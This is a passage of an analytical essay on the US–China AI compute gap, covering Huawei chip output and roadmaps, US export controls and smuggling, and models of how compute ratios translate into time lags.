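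The 9x figure is uncertain because Nvidia hasn't settled Rubin Ultra's design. Epoch AI assumes 38 petaflop/s in 4-bit and 256 gigabytes of memory, but earlier reports put the chip's memory at one terabyte. With that much memory and 70 petaflop/s, the top of Epoch AI's range, the chip's compute per gigabyte would roughly halve, as would Nvidia's advantage on that measure.

Huawei's estimated output is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028, but these figures are not comparable because the first includes foreign HBM and the 950PR and the second includes neither. On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output grows about eightfold in two years, from roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents to just under 1 million. The 2028 figure is only slightly more than the 880,000 Huawei makes from all sources in 2026.

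Nvidia's past output can be used to convert these quantities into lags. McGuire reports that Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and that 80 percent of them were Blackwells. Counting each Blackwell as 2.3 H100s and each older chip as one gives about 9 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and a little over 2 million in 2024. The compute in AI chips sold worldwide was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If Nvidia's sales grew at the same rates, its output in 2023 was around 0.6 million H100-equivalents. The lags below could be off by about half a year.

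| Case | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Lag behind Nvidia's output (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 0.88 million | 2.5 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | 4.5 |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | 11 million | 3 |
| 2030, optimistic expansion of Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 4.5 |

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM in 2028, its lag would be about two years longer than in 2026, because its output would be barely higher than the 2026 total from all memory sources. The smuggling case is deliberately extreme, since Huawei would have to smuggle more than $40 billion worth of memory in a single year, which Epoch AI calls implausible. Smuggled Nvidia chips are a separate channel. An elevenfold increase in output would shorten the lag by only about a year and a half, because Nvidia's output grew so fast in 2024 and 2025.

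The 2030 case assumes that China produces 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Even with that supply, Huawei would produce less compute in 2030 than Nvidia does in 2026. Huawei would therefore take more than four years to match Nvidia's 2026 output, although its current lag is about two and a half years.

### Stacked logic

Huawei's long-term response to the lithography controls is LogicFolding, a technique that splits a chip's logic between two or more stacked layers. This fits more transistors into each square millimeter and shortens the distance some signals travel. Huawei says that partly folding a 2026 phone chip raised its transistor density by 54 percent. The company aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031, about two years after TSMC plans to have one.

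AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone-sized dies have no defects. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. A two-layer stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 percent of the large ones, before counting bonding failures. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

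Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers made on a 1.6-nanometer process. If so, its transistor density will be nearly four times that of the Ascend 970. Huawei can still import most of the bonding equipment for two layers, but export controls cover some tools it would need for better yields and for a third layer. Stacking could therefore shorten Huawei's lag after 2030, but it can't shorten it much before then.

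### Higher production estimates

Some estimates of Chinese manufacturing are far higher. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculate that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of Nvidia's output, and would put Huawei's output about a year and a half behind Nvidia's. Ending the HBM shortage completely would therefore cut Huawei's lag in output by about one year.

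With Chinese HBM alone, Patel and colleagues expected only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. Epoch AI's total is five times as high mainly because it adds 430,000 910Cs with foreign memory and 750,000 950PRs with slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei then designed the 950PR around it.

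Estimates of Huawei's production have been too low before. In late 2025, McGuire tested a deliberately aggressive assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, double the highest public estimate McGuire had found. Epoch AI now gives 800,000 as its ordinary estimate for 2025. But even in McGuire's aggressive case, where Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, Huawei's output falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

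Some figures also count dies instead of chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. A 910C contains two dies, so that is enough for about 800,000 chips. This is roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate, even though the die count is almost the same number as that estimate.

### The accelerated roadmap

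On September 17, 2026, Huawei moved up the schedule for its next chips. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Huawei originally planned a single Ascend 960 for late 2027. Huawei has now split it into two versions, and one should be ready three quarters early and the other one quarter early, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). The performance figures for the chips from 2027 on come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

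| Chip | Date | 8-bit petaflop/s | 4-bit petaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 |

Between the 950 and the 970, 4-bit performance now rises sevenfold instead of fourfold, but 8-bit performance rises only 3.6-fold, slightly less than under the old plan. At 4-bit precision, the 970 would be slightly faster than Nvidia's B300 from 2025, a lag of three years. At 8-bit precision, it would still be slower than the B200 from late 2024, a lag of more than four years. This assumes that the B200's 8-bit speed is double its 16-bit speed, or about 4.5 petaflop/s.

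The new schedule also casts doubt on the ratio of 17.5. Rubin's 35 petaflop/s in 4-bit is 17.5 times the Ascend 950's 2, but about 9 times the 960DT's 4 and 4.4 times the 960PR's 8. Epoch AI cites reports that the larger Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed until 2028. If Huawei keeps to its new dates and Nvidia has nothing much faster than Rubin in 2027, the 4-bit ratio measured against the 960PR could end that year below its present 6.75. The ratio would still grow a little if measured against the 960DT, which has faster memory and is the closer match for Nvidia's main chips.

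Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, took the new roadmap into account a week after the announcement and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030 in both chip performance and total compute. The chip performance figures give some support for this. Nvidia went from 13.5 petaflop/s in 4-bit with the B300 to 35 with Rubin, a factor of 2.6 in about a year. Huawei plans only to double its performance between 2028 and 2029, covering most of the same range. At those rates, its lag would grow again by about three months a year.

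Huawei's new chips add little to its total output as measured by Epoch AI, which counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit performance. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 already assumes an Ascend 980 with 16 petaflop/s in 4-bit, or about 8 in 8-bit, since chips are usually twice as fast in 4-bit. Huawei now promises 28 petaflop/s in 4-bit but only 7.2 in 8-bit. The change would greatly help a developer that can do most of its work in 4-bit, but would give almost no benefit to one that needs 8-bit.

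Faster chips also don't solve the supply problem. Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and it has put off selling its AI chips worldwide for the same reason (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The 960PR might help, because its memory has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei may again be using a slower type that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Epoch AI's estimates for 2027 and 2028 leave out chips with this slower memory, yet in 2026 the 950PR accounts for about three times as much compute as all the Ascends with Chinese HBM. If Huawei can sell a million or more 960PRs a year, its output in 2028 could be at least double the Chinese-HBM estimate, although much of that compute would suit prefill better than training.

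## Chip sales to China: how export controls slow the follower's growth

Huawei is only one source of China's compute. Chinese companies also buy American chips under license, smuggle in chips they can't buy legally, and rent chips in data centers abroad. By November 2026, US rules restricted all three channels. Most rules reduce purchases but don't affect the chips China already has. A new rule can therefore cut China's purchases almost in half while the compute ratio and the current lag change little for months.

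### Purchases first, the stock later

Suppose the leader has 5 units of compute and the follower has 1. Both stocks triple every year, so the lead is 18 months whether we measure it as current lag or catch-up time. Chips retire at a rate of a fifth of the stock per year. To keep tripling, the follower must now buy chips at a pace of about 1.3 units a year: 1.1 for growth (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0.2 to replace retired chips. That pace would normally rise with the stock, but a new export control freezes it at 1.3.

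| Year | Follower buys | Follower retires | Follower's stock | Growth | Leader's stock | Ratio | Current lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | | 1 | | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0x | 15 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4x | 45 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.2x | 135 | 39 | 40 |

The freeze cuts the follower's first-year purchases by 45 percent, from about 2.4 units to 1.3. Its stock still doubles that year, because 1.3 units is large relative to a stock of 1. By the third year, the same purchases are small relative to the stock, and nearly half of them just replace retired chips. The lag therefore grows by four months in the first year, eight in the second and ten in the third.

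The catch-up time changes much sooner. It rises from 18 months to 78 on the day the freeze begins, because the follower will need that long to reach the leader's present 5 units if the freeze lasts. The follower's stock can never exceed 6.5 units, because at that size retirements equal purchases. The leader passes that level within three months, and the follower will never match any stock the leader has after that.

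If the freeze ends after one year and the follower goes back to tripling its stock annually, its lag stays at 22 months, because it is only matching the leader's earlier pace. Even that requires it to double its purchases immediately, to 2.6 units a year. To recover the lost four months, it would have to grow faster than 3x a year for a while.

The follower can suddenly lose access to chips it rents, unlike chips it owns. If it rents a quarter of its compute abroad and a new rule ends the rentals, the compute ratio rises from 5 to 6.7 and the lag immediately grows by three months. A freeze on purchases takes nine or ten months to have the same effect.

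### From the first controls to the H20

The US controls on AI chips began with a rule of October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes that rule and tightens it. Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, two chips for China that had slower links to other chips but computed nearly as fast as the originals. China's purchases of raw compute therefore probably didn't fall much until the 2023 rule covered those chips too.

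Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much weaker in raw compute but still good at running trained models. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington warned that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were about to receive more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. The US government then began to require licenses for the H20. IFP later estimated that an H200 is almost six times as powerful as an H20, which would make the order equal in raw compute to about 220,000 H200s.

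Later in 2025, Washington approved limited H20 exports, and Chinese regulators banned companies from buying the chip. A blocked purchase has the same effect on the stock of chips in China whichever government blocks it. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) suggests that the ban was meant to create demand for Chinese chips or to gain leverage in negotiations over better American ones.

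The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. These controls reduce China's chip purchases indirectly, by limiting what Huawei and others can make.

### The B30A and H200 decisions

In the fall of 2025 the Trump administration considered allowing Nvidia to sell China the B30A, a new chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. Halving a chip's performance does little to hold back a buyer who can connect twice as many. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

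The administration rejected sales of the B30A to China in November but approved sales of the H200, an older chip, in December. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an H200 training cluster costs about 50 percent more than an equivalent B300 cluster when both compute with 8-bit numbers. IFP also found that the H200 is nearly as cost-effective as the newer chips for many workloads that run trained models.

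The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced a presumption that the government would refuse a license with case-by-case review for chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it computes with. The H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The B30A would have had a TPP of about 30,000.

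The rule also sets conditions on each license:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports must not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments of that product to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
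- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

Unlike the limits on individual chips, the condition on total shipments caps the quantity sold. An applicant must report how many units it has shipped in the United States so far, so the cap appears to be cumulative. As American buyers move from the H200 to Blackwell and Rubin chips, their H200 orders will stop, and so the cap will stop rising. Later chips don't qualify. The rule therefore gave China a limited extra supply of compute that could not keep growing along with American purchases.

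Nvidia's actual sales to China were small, at $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). That was 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. If an H200 costs about $30,000, China got around 80,000 of them. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this is around 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei makes almost three times that much compute in an average quarter of 2026.

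Nvidia has now ended even those sales, although the government had not withdrawn its approval. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper chips to China and that its revenue forecast included no such sales, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has probably brought in more chips than the H200 licenses. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026. If many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more computing per watt, the total computing power would be higher.

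Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, but China records the country where the server was made. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there.

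Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, fall into the same customs category, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling. The price is better evidence, because servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. That is about 3 percent of Nvidia's annual data center revenue at the latest quarterly rate, close to the 4 percent that IFP had assumed for smuggling.

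### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can also use American chips that never enter China. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

The government first clarified that the older 2023 requirement still applied, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31. Exporters had asked whether the requirement lapsed in May 2025, when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. The guidance didn't require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

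The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed rentals themselves in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in its guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

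An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million across linked data centers, which is about 750 H100s or 200 B300s. By comparison, the American developer xAI had 150,000 H100s and 80,000 newer chips in its Colossus cluster in June 2025.

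The rule also gives data centers that already rent this much compute to Chinese companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those for American-owned customers, and makes it harder for some chip designers to use foreign factories.

On November 23 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted buyers, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Some suppliers had already become cautious. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. *The Information*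 expects severe consequences for Chinese developers. Its article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also covers American efforts to stop them from training on the outputs of American models.

If enforcement works, November's measures will first reduce the compute that Chinese developers can rent, with most of the effect by early 2027. They will reduce China's own stock later, as chips that would have been sold or smuggled fail to arrive. One route to compute still seems open, as Nanos and colleagues noted in December that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

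### What one year's purchases do to the lead

In its 2025 report on Blackwell sales, IFP estimated how much compute the United States and China would each buy in 2026 under different policies. It expected American companies to make chips equal to 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies to make the equivalent of 167,000. It assumed US buyers would get three quarters of the American chips not sold to China. With no exports to China and no smuggling, US purchases would be about 5.2 million B300-equivalents, or 31 times China's.

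If the US buys 31 times as much AI compute as China in one year, its total stock will still be much less than 31 times China's. IFP estimated that the US had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity when it wrote the report. Suppose the US starts the year with 5 units and China with 1, and the US stock triples to 15. Ignoring retirements, the US has bought 10 units, and the stock ratio at the end of the year depends on the purchase ratio.

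| IFP scenario for 2026 | US purchases relative to China's | Stock ratio after one year | Current lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 | 11 | 27 |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4 percent of American chips | 11.7 | 8.1 | 23 |
| B30A sales equal to China's former share of Nvidia's business | 4.0 | 4.3 | 16 |

The American lead starts at 18 months, so even large B30A sales would have shortened it by only two months in the first year. But the lead would have been 11 months shorter with those sales than under a complete ban. Smuggling shortens it by nearly four months, although only 4 percent of American output is smuggled.

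In IFP's most aggressive scenario, every American chipmaker sells freely to China, which then buys 1.1 times as much compute as the United States. If only H200 sales were unrestricted, IFP estimates that the United States would have a compute advantage of 1.2 to 6.7 times, depending on how much China buys and how well developers can use 4-bit computing, which Blackwell chips support but Hopper chips like the H200 don't.

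The number format also affects the estimate for a complete ban. IFP's H200 report gives a purchase ratio of 21 if Blackwells are measured in 8-bit and 49 if they are measured in 4-bit. Epoch AI's later estimates support the lower figure. Nvidia makes about 26 times as much 8-bit compute as Huawei in 2026, and if three quarters of it goes to American buyers, those buyers get about 20 times Huawei's output. This comparison leaves out other chipmakers in both countries.

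Events in 2026 probably came closest to the smuggling scenario, with some H200 sales added. The administration didn't allow B30A sales, and H200 sales to China made up 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, far below the 14 percent of all American chip revenue that China would have accounted for in the B30A scenario.

### Estimates of the national ratio

The present lead depends on the stock ratio, for which recent estimates range from about 6 to 11. In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a report for IFP, Pilz and Khan (2026) estimate a ratio of 10 to 1 between the top five developers in each country, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. For the countries as a whole, they estimate 8 to 1 if compute is assigned to the user's country and 11 to 1 if it is assigned to the country where the chips are.

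In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) gives a ratio of US to Chinese compute of 9 to 1 and argues that this ratio is America's real advantage over China, more than its research lead of a few months. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, starts the scenarios in its December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, from a ratio of about 6 to 1. Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, so chips that Chinese firms rent abroad count as China's.

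| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio | Current lag at 3x growth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, 2025 | AI supercomputing capacity | 5 | 18 |
| Rhodium Group, 2026 | Compute in the US and compute available to Chinese firms | 6 | 20 |
| Pilz and Khan, 2026 | Compute by the user's country | 8 | 23 |
| Parrack, 2026 | National AI compute | 9 | 24 |
| Pilz and Khan, 2026 | Top five developers | 10 | 25 |
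| Pilz and Khan, 2026 | Compute by location | 11 | 26 |

The highest ratio in the table is more than double the lowest, but the lags differ by only eight months. Pilz and Khan's wider interval, with ratios from 6 to 18, corresponds to lags of 20 to 32 months. If undetected smuggling gave China 20 percent more compute, the lag would shorten by only two months.

Pilz and Khan's two national ratios also give a rough idea of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States has 8 times as much compute as China when counted by user and 11 times as much when counted by location. If American users have about as much compute as is located in the United States, Chinese users get about 27 percent of theirs from abroad. Losing all of it would lengthen the lag by three or four months. The November rule's limits on rentals probably can't add much more than that at first, and may add less,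 since some data centers may get licenses and some Chinese developers may move their work to chips in China.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Few people dispute that the controls reduce China's purchases now, but they disagree about whether the controls also make Chinese chip production grow faster later. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is among those who think they do. In Rhodium Group's summary of this side of the debate, tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner, and the United States would miss the chance to keep China dependent on American compute. On this view, every chip Nvidia can't sell leaves more revenue for Huawei to invest in better chips and factories.

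IFP replies that Huawei already sells everything it can make. Factories, equipment and memory limit its output, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones. IFP also expects Beijing to protect the domestic industry in any case, by subsidizing chipmakers and keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. McGuire adds that China's chip shortage will get worse as its demand grows.

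IFP's argument is strong for the next year or two, when losing some customers to Nvidia would hardly change how many chips Huawei makes. It is weaker over five years, because a chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory has to guess who will be buying when it opens, and a guaranteed domestic market makes the factory a safer investment. Huawei also designed the Ascend 950PR around slower memory, which suggests that controls can push a company to find substitutes it wouldn't otherwise need.

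The evidence so far can't settle whether chip sales weaken China's drive for self-reliance. Huawei moved up its chip schedule in September 2026, while Nvidia was still selling H200s to China, which fits IFP's view that sales don't weaken it. But Nvidia sold so few H200s that the episode is a poor test of what large sales would do.

RAND makes a more modest case for controls. It acknowledges that the United States repeatedly acted too late but argues that controls have still slowed China substantially. In its view, they hold back a country's whole AI industry more than they hold back any single training run. That is plausible, since a developer short of chips can still put most of the chips it has into one important model.

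Rhodium Group's scenarios help show how much China's access to compute depends on US policy. In the first, the US government makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies. In the second, it strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licenses to sell H200 chips to China.

| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
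|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If controls have no effect on Chinese chipmaking, the strict policy leaves the United States with a larger ratio in 2030 than deals would. The ratio is 17 instead of 5 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, and 5 instead of 3 if it grows fast. At 3x annual growth, these differences are worth an extra 13 months and 6 months of lead, respectively. But suppose Huang is right, and strict controls are the reason that Chinese chipmaking grows fast. Then the choice is between strict controls with fast growth and deals with slow growth. Both end with a ratio of 5, so the strict policy does no worse by 2030. However, China's compute would by then be growing faster under strict controls, and might soon exceed what it would have been under deals.

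The strict policy also gives the United States a much larger lead in 2027. How much that matters depends on when a lead is most useful. Anthropic and others who favor tight controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors and the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute. Those who expect more gradual progress have less reason to value a lead in 2027 over one in 2030.

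The ratio of 12 in 2027 assumes a severe shock to China. If the ratio doubles from 6 in a single year while American compute triples, China's compute grows only 1.5-fold. In the earlier example, the follower's compute still doubled with its purchases frozen. To grow only 1.5-fold, the follower would have to cut its purchases by about two fifths, or lose a quarter of its compute at once on top of the freeze. China could lose that much if it rents as large a share of its compute abroad as Pilz and Khan's figures suggest and the United States stops nearly all of those rentals. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between its two scenarios is most likely.

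To bring the ratio back down from 12 to 5 by 2030, China's compute would have to grow about a third faster than America's every year. If American compute keeps tripling each year, China's would have to quadruple. If American growth slows to 2x, China would need only about 2.7x, but a ratio of 5 would then mean a lag of 28 months instead of 18.

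## The capital limit on training systems after 2028

A given compute ratio is worth a longer lead if compute growth slows on both sides, and a shortage of money could slow it without any change in policy. Each generation of training system costs several times as much as the one before. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov (2025), argues that spending can't keep rising at this pace much beyond 2028 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success. Without that success, Nesov expects compute to grow only about 1.4x a year, which would make a tenfold ratio worth almost seven years.

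### From 3.55x a year to 1.4x

Nesov compares three generations of training system. The table converts Nesov's 16-bit figures into H100s.

| Year | System | Compute, in H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, which trained GPT-4 | 7,200 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 million | $22 billion to $28 billion |

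Compute grew about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. Between 2024 and 2026 it grew 3.3x a year, the product of 2.35x annual growth in the cost of a system and about 1.4x annual growth in price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys. Growth was a little faster before 2024, so at the same cost growth, the four-year average would need price-performance gains closer to 1.5x a year.

If costs keep growing 2.35x a year, the leading training system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov finds the 2028 figure just about plausible but thinks the 2030 figure probably can't happen unless AI is far more capable by then. Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, which is 1.4x a year. The 2028 system would have about 2,000 times the compute of the one that trained GPT-4 six years earlier, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take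 22 years, until 2050.

Nesov also expects developers to run short of text. A model might need to train on 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to make the best use of the 2028 system, and the largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. Extra compute might then improve models less than it does now, which would make a compute lead a weaker guide to a lead in capability.

### How the lag gets from 22 months to 82

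Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute. Both grow 3.55x a year until a certain day and 1.4x a year afterward, so the ratio stays at ten. The basic rule gives a lead of 22 months at the first rate and 82 months at the second. But the current lag can't jump from 22 to 82 months overnight, because it measures how long ago the leader had the compute the follower has now. On the day growth slows, it is still 22 months.

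After that day, the follower grows at a logarithmic rate of ln 1.4, or 0.34, through levels that the leader passed at ln 3.55, or 1.27. The general rule gives

dB/dt = 1 − 0.34/1.27 = 0.73 years per year

which is nearly nine months a year. The lag keeps lengthening at this pace until the follower reaches the level where the leader was when growth slowed. That level is ten times the follower's compute on that day, so at 1.4x a year the follower needs 82 months to get there. Over those 82 months the lag grows by 60 months, from 22 to 82. From then on, the follower is retracing a stretch that the leader also covered at 1.4x, and the lag stays constant.

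The catch-up time changes earlier because it depends on the follower's future growth. It starts to rise 22 months before the slowdown, because from then on the follower is still catching up to the leader's level when the slowdown begins.

| Date | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Current lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months before growth slows | 1 | 0.1 | 22 | 22 |
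| 12 months before | 2.8 | 0.28 | 22 | 49 |
| The day growth slows | 10 | 1 | 22 | 82 |
| 2 years after | 20 | 2 | 39 | 82 |
| 4 years after | 38 | 3.8 | 57 | 82 |
| 82 months after | 100 | 10 | 82 | 82 |

If growth slows at the end of 2028, the current lag will not reach 82 months until late 2035. Someone who measures it at the end of 2030 will find a lag of 39 months and may conclude that the slowdown has had only a modest effect, even though the follower will need almost seven more years to reach the leader's level at that time.

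### Is 1.4x too low?

One reader of Nesov's post split the growth of training systems into three physical factors: the compute per square millimeter of chip, the total area of AI chips that factories produce, and the share of those chips in a single system. The reader estimated that these were growing 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year, or about 3.4x combined. The share of chips in one system can't grow forever. If it stops growing, while the area produced grows 1.3x a year and compute per square millimeter grows 1.2x, the compute of training systems grows 1.56x a year.

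Nesov arrived at nearly the same number by assuming that spending would grow 1.1x a year alongside the 1.4x gain in price-performance, and agreed that the second 2,000-fold increase might come in 2045 instead of 2050. At 1.55x a year, a tenfold ratio is worth 63 months. The lag would rise to that level by about eight months a year over a little more than five years. It would be hard to tell which forecast was right in the first few years, since two years after the slowdown the lag would be 38 months at 1.55x and 39 months at 1.4x.

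Another objection is that competition could shrink Nvidia's profit margins. Nesov calculates that this could cut the cost of a system by at most 60 percent, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The saving can also happen only once. If it came before 2029, it would speed up growth in the fast period and leave less of the saving for the slow one.

Price-performance could also improve by less than 1.4x a year. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so if spending on AI chips stopped growing, research budgets might stop growing too, and chips would improve more slowly. This seems a serious risk to weigh against the more optimistic replies, because the lead is very sensitive to growth rates this low. At 1.2x a year, a tenfold compute ratio would be worth a lead of more than twelve years.

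### Construction times and the length of training runs

Epoch AI expects a slowdown for a different reason: larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each step takes longer than the last, so they wait longer to find out whether it paid off.

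| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Time from planning to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
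| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, though it says the effect could be much smaller. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2x a year. Simple extrapolation gives it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times delay that to around 2035. Spending would then grow about 1.5x a year on average. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, compute would grow a little over 2x a year, a much milder slowdown than Nesov's, and a tenfold compute ratio would be worth about three years.

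It would also affect the leader and the follower at different times. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute builds smaller sites and doesn't face the longest delays until it reaches the leader's present size. If it slows at the same levels of compute as the leader did, it matches the leader's earlier pace, so the lag stays about constant while the ratio shrinks.

A ceiling on what anyone will pay for one system would help the follower even more. When the leader's system costs $140 billion, a system with a tenth of the compute costs about $14 billion, so the follower can keep raising its spending after the leader has stopped. If the follower's compute grows 3.55x a year and the leader's grows 1.4x, the follower catches up in about two and a half years. The time lead therefore increases from 22 months to 82 only if funding stops growing for both sides at about the same time, as it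 might after a crash in AI investment.

The nine-month limit on training runs will slow the growth of training compute too. For a model due by a certain date, an earlier start gives more training time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate g, a run of T years is worth T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance 1.35x. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 14 months. If algorithms improved more slowly, at 2x a year, the limit would rise to twelve months.

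Training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Once they stop getting longer, around 2027, the 5x annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6x. That is almost exactly Nesov's figure for training systems, which assumes runs of a constant three and a half months. That slowdown would eventually lengthen the lead that a tenfold ratio in training compute is worth from 17 months to 22, even if nobody cut spending.

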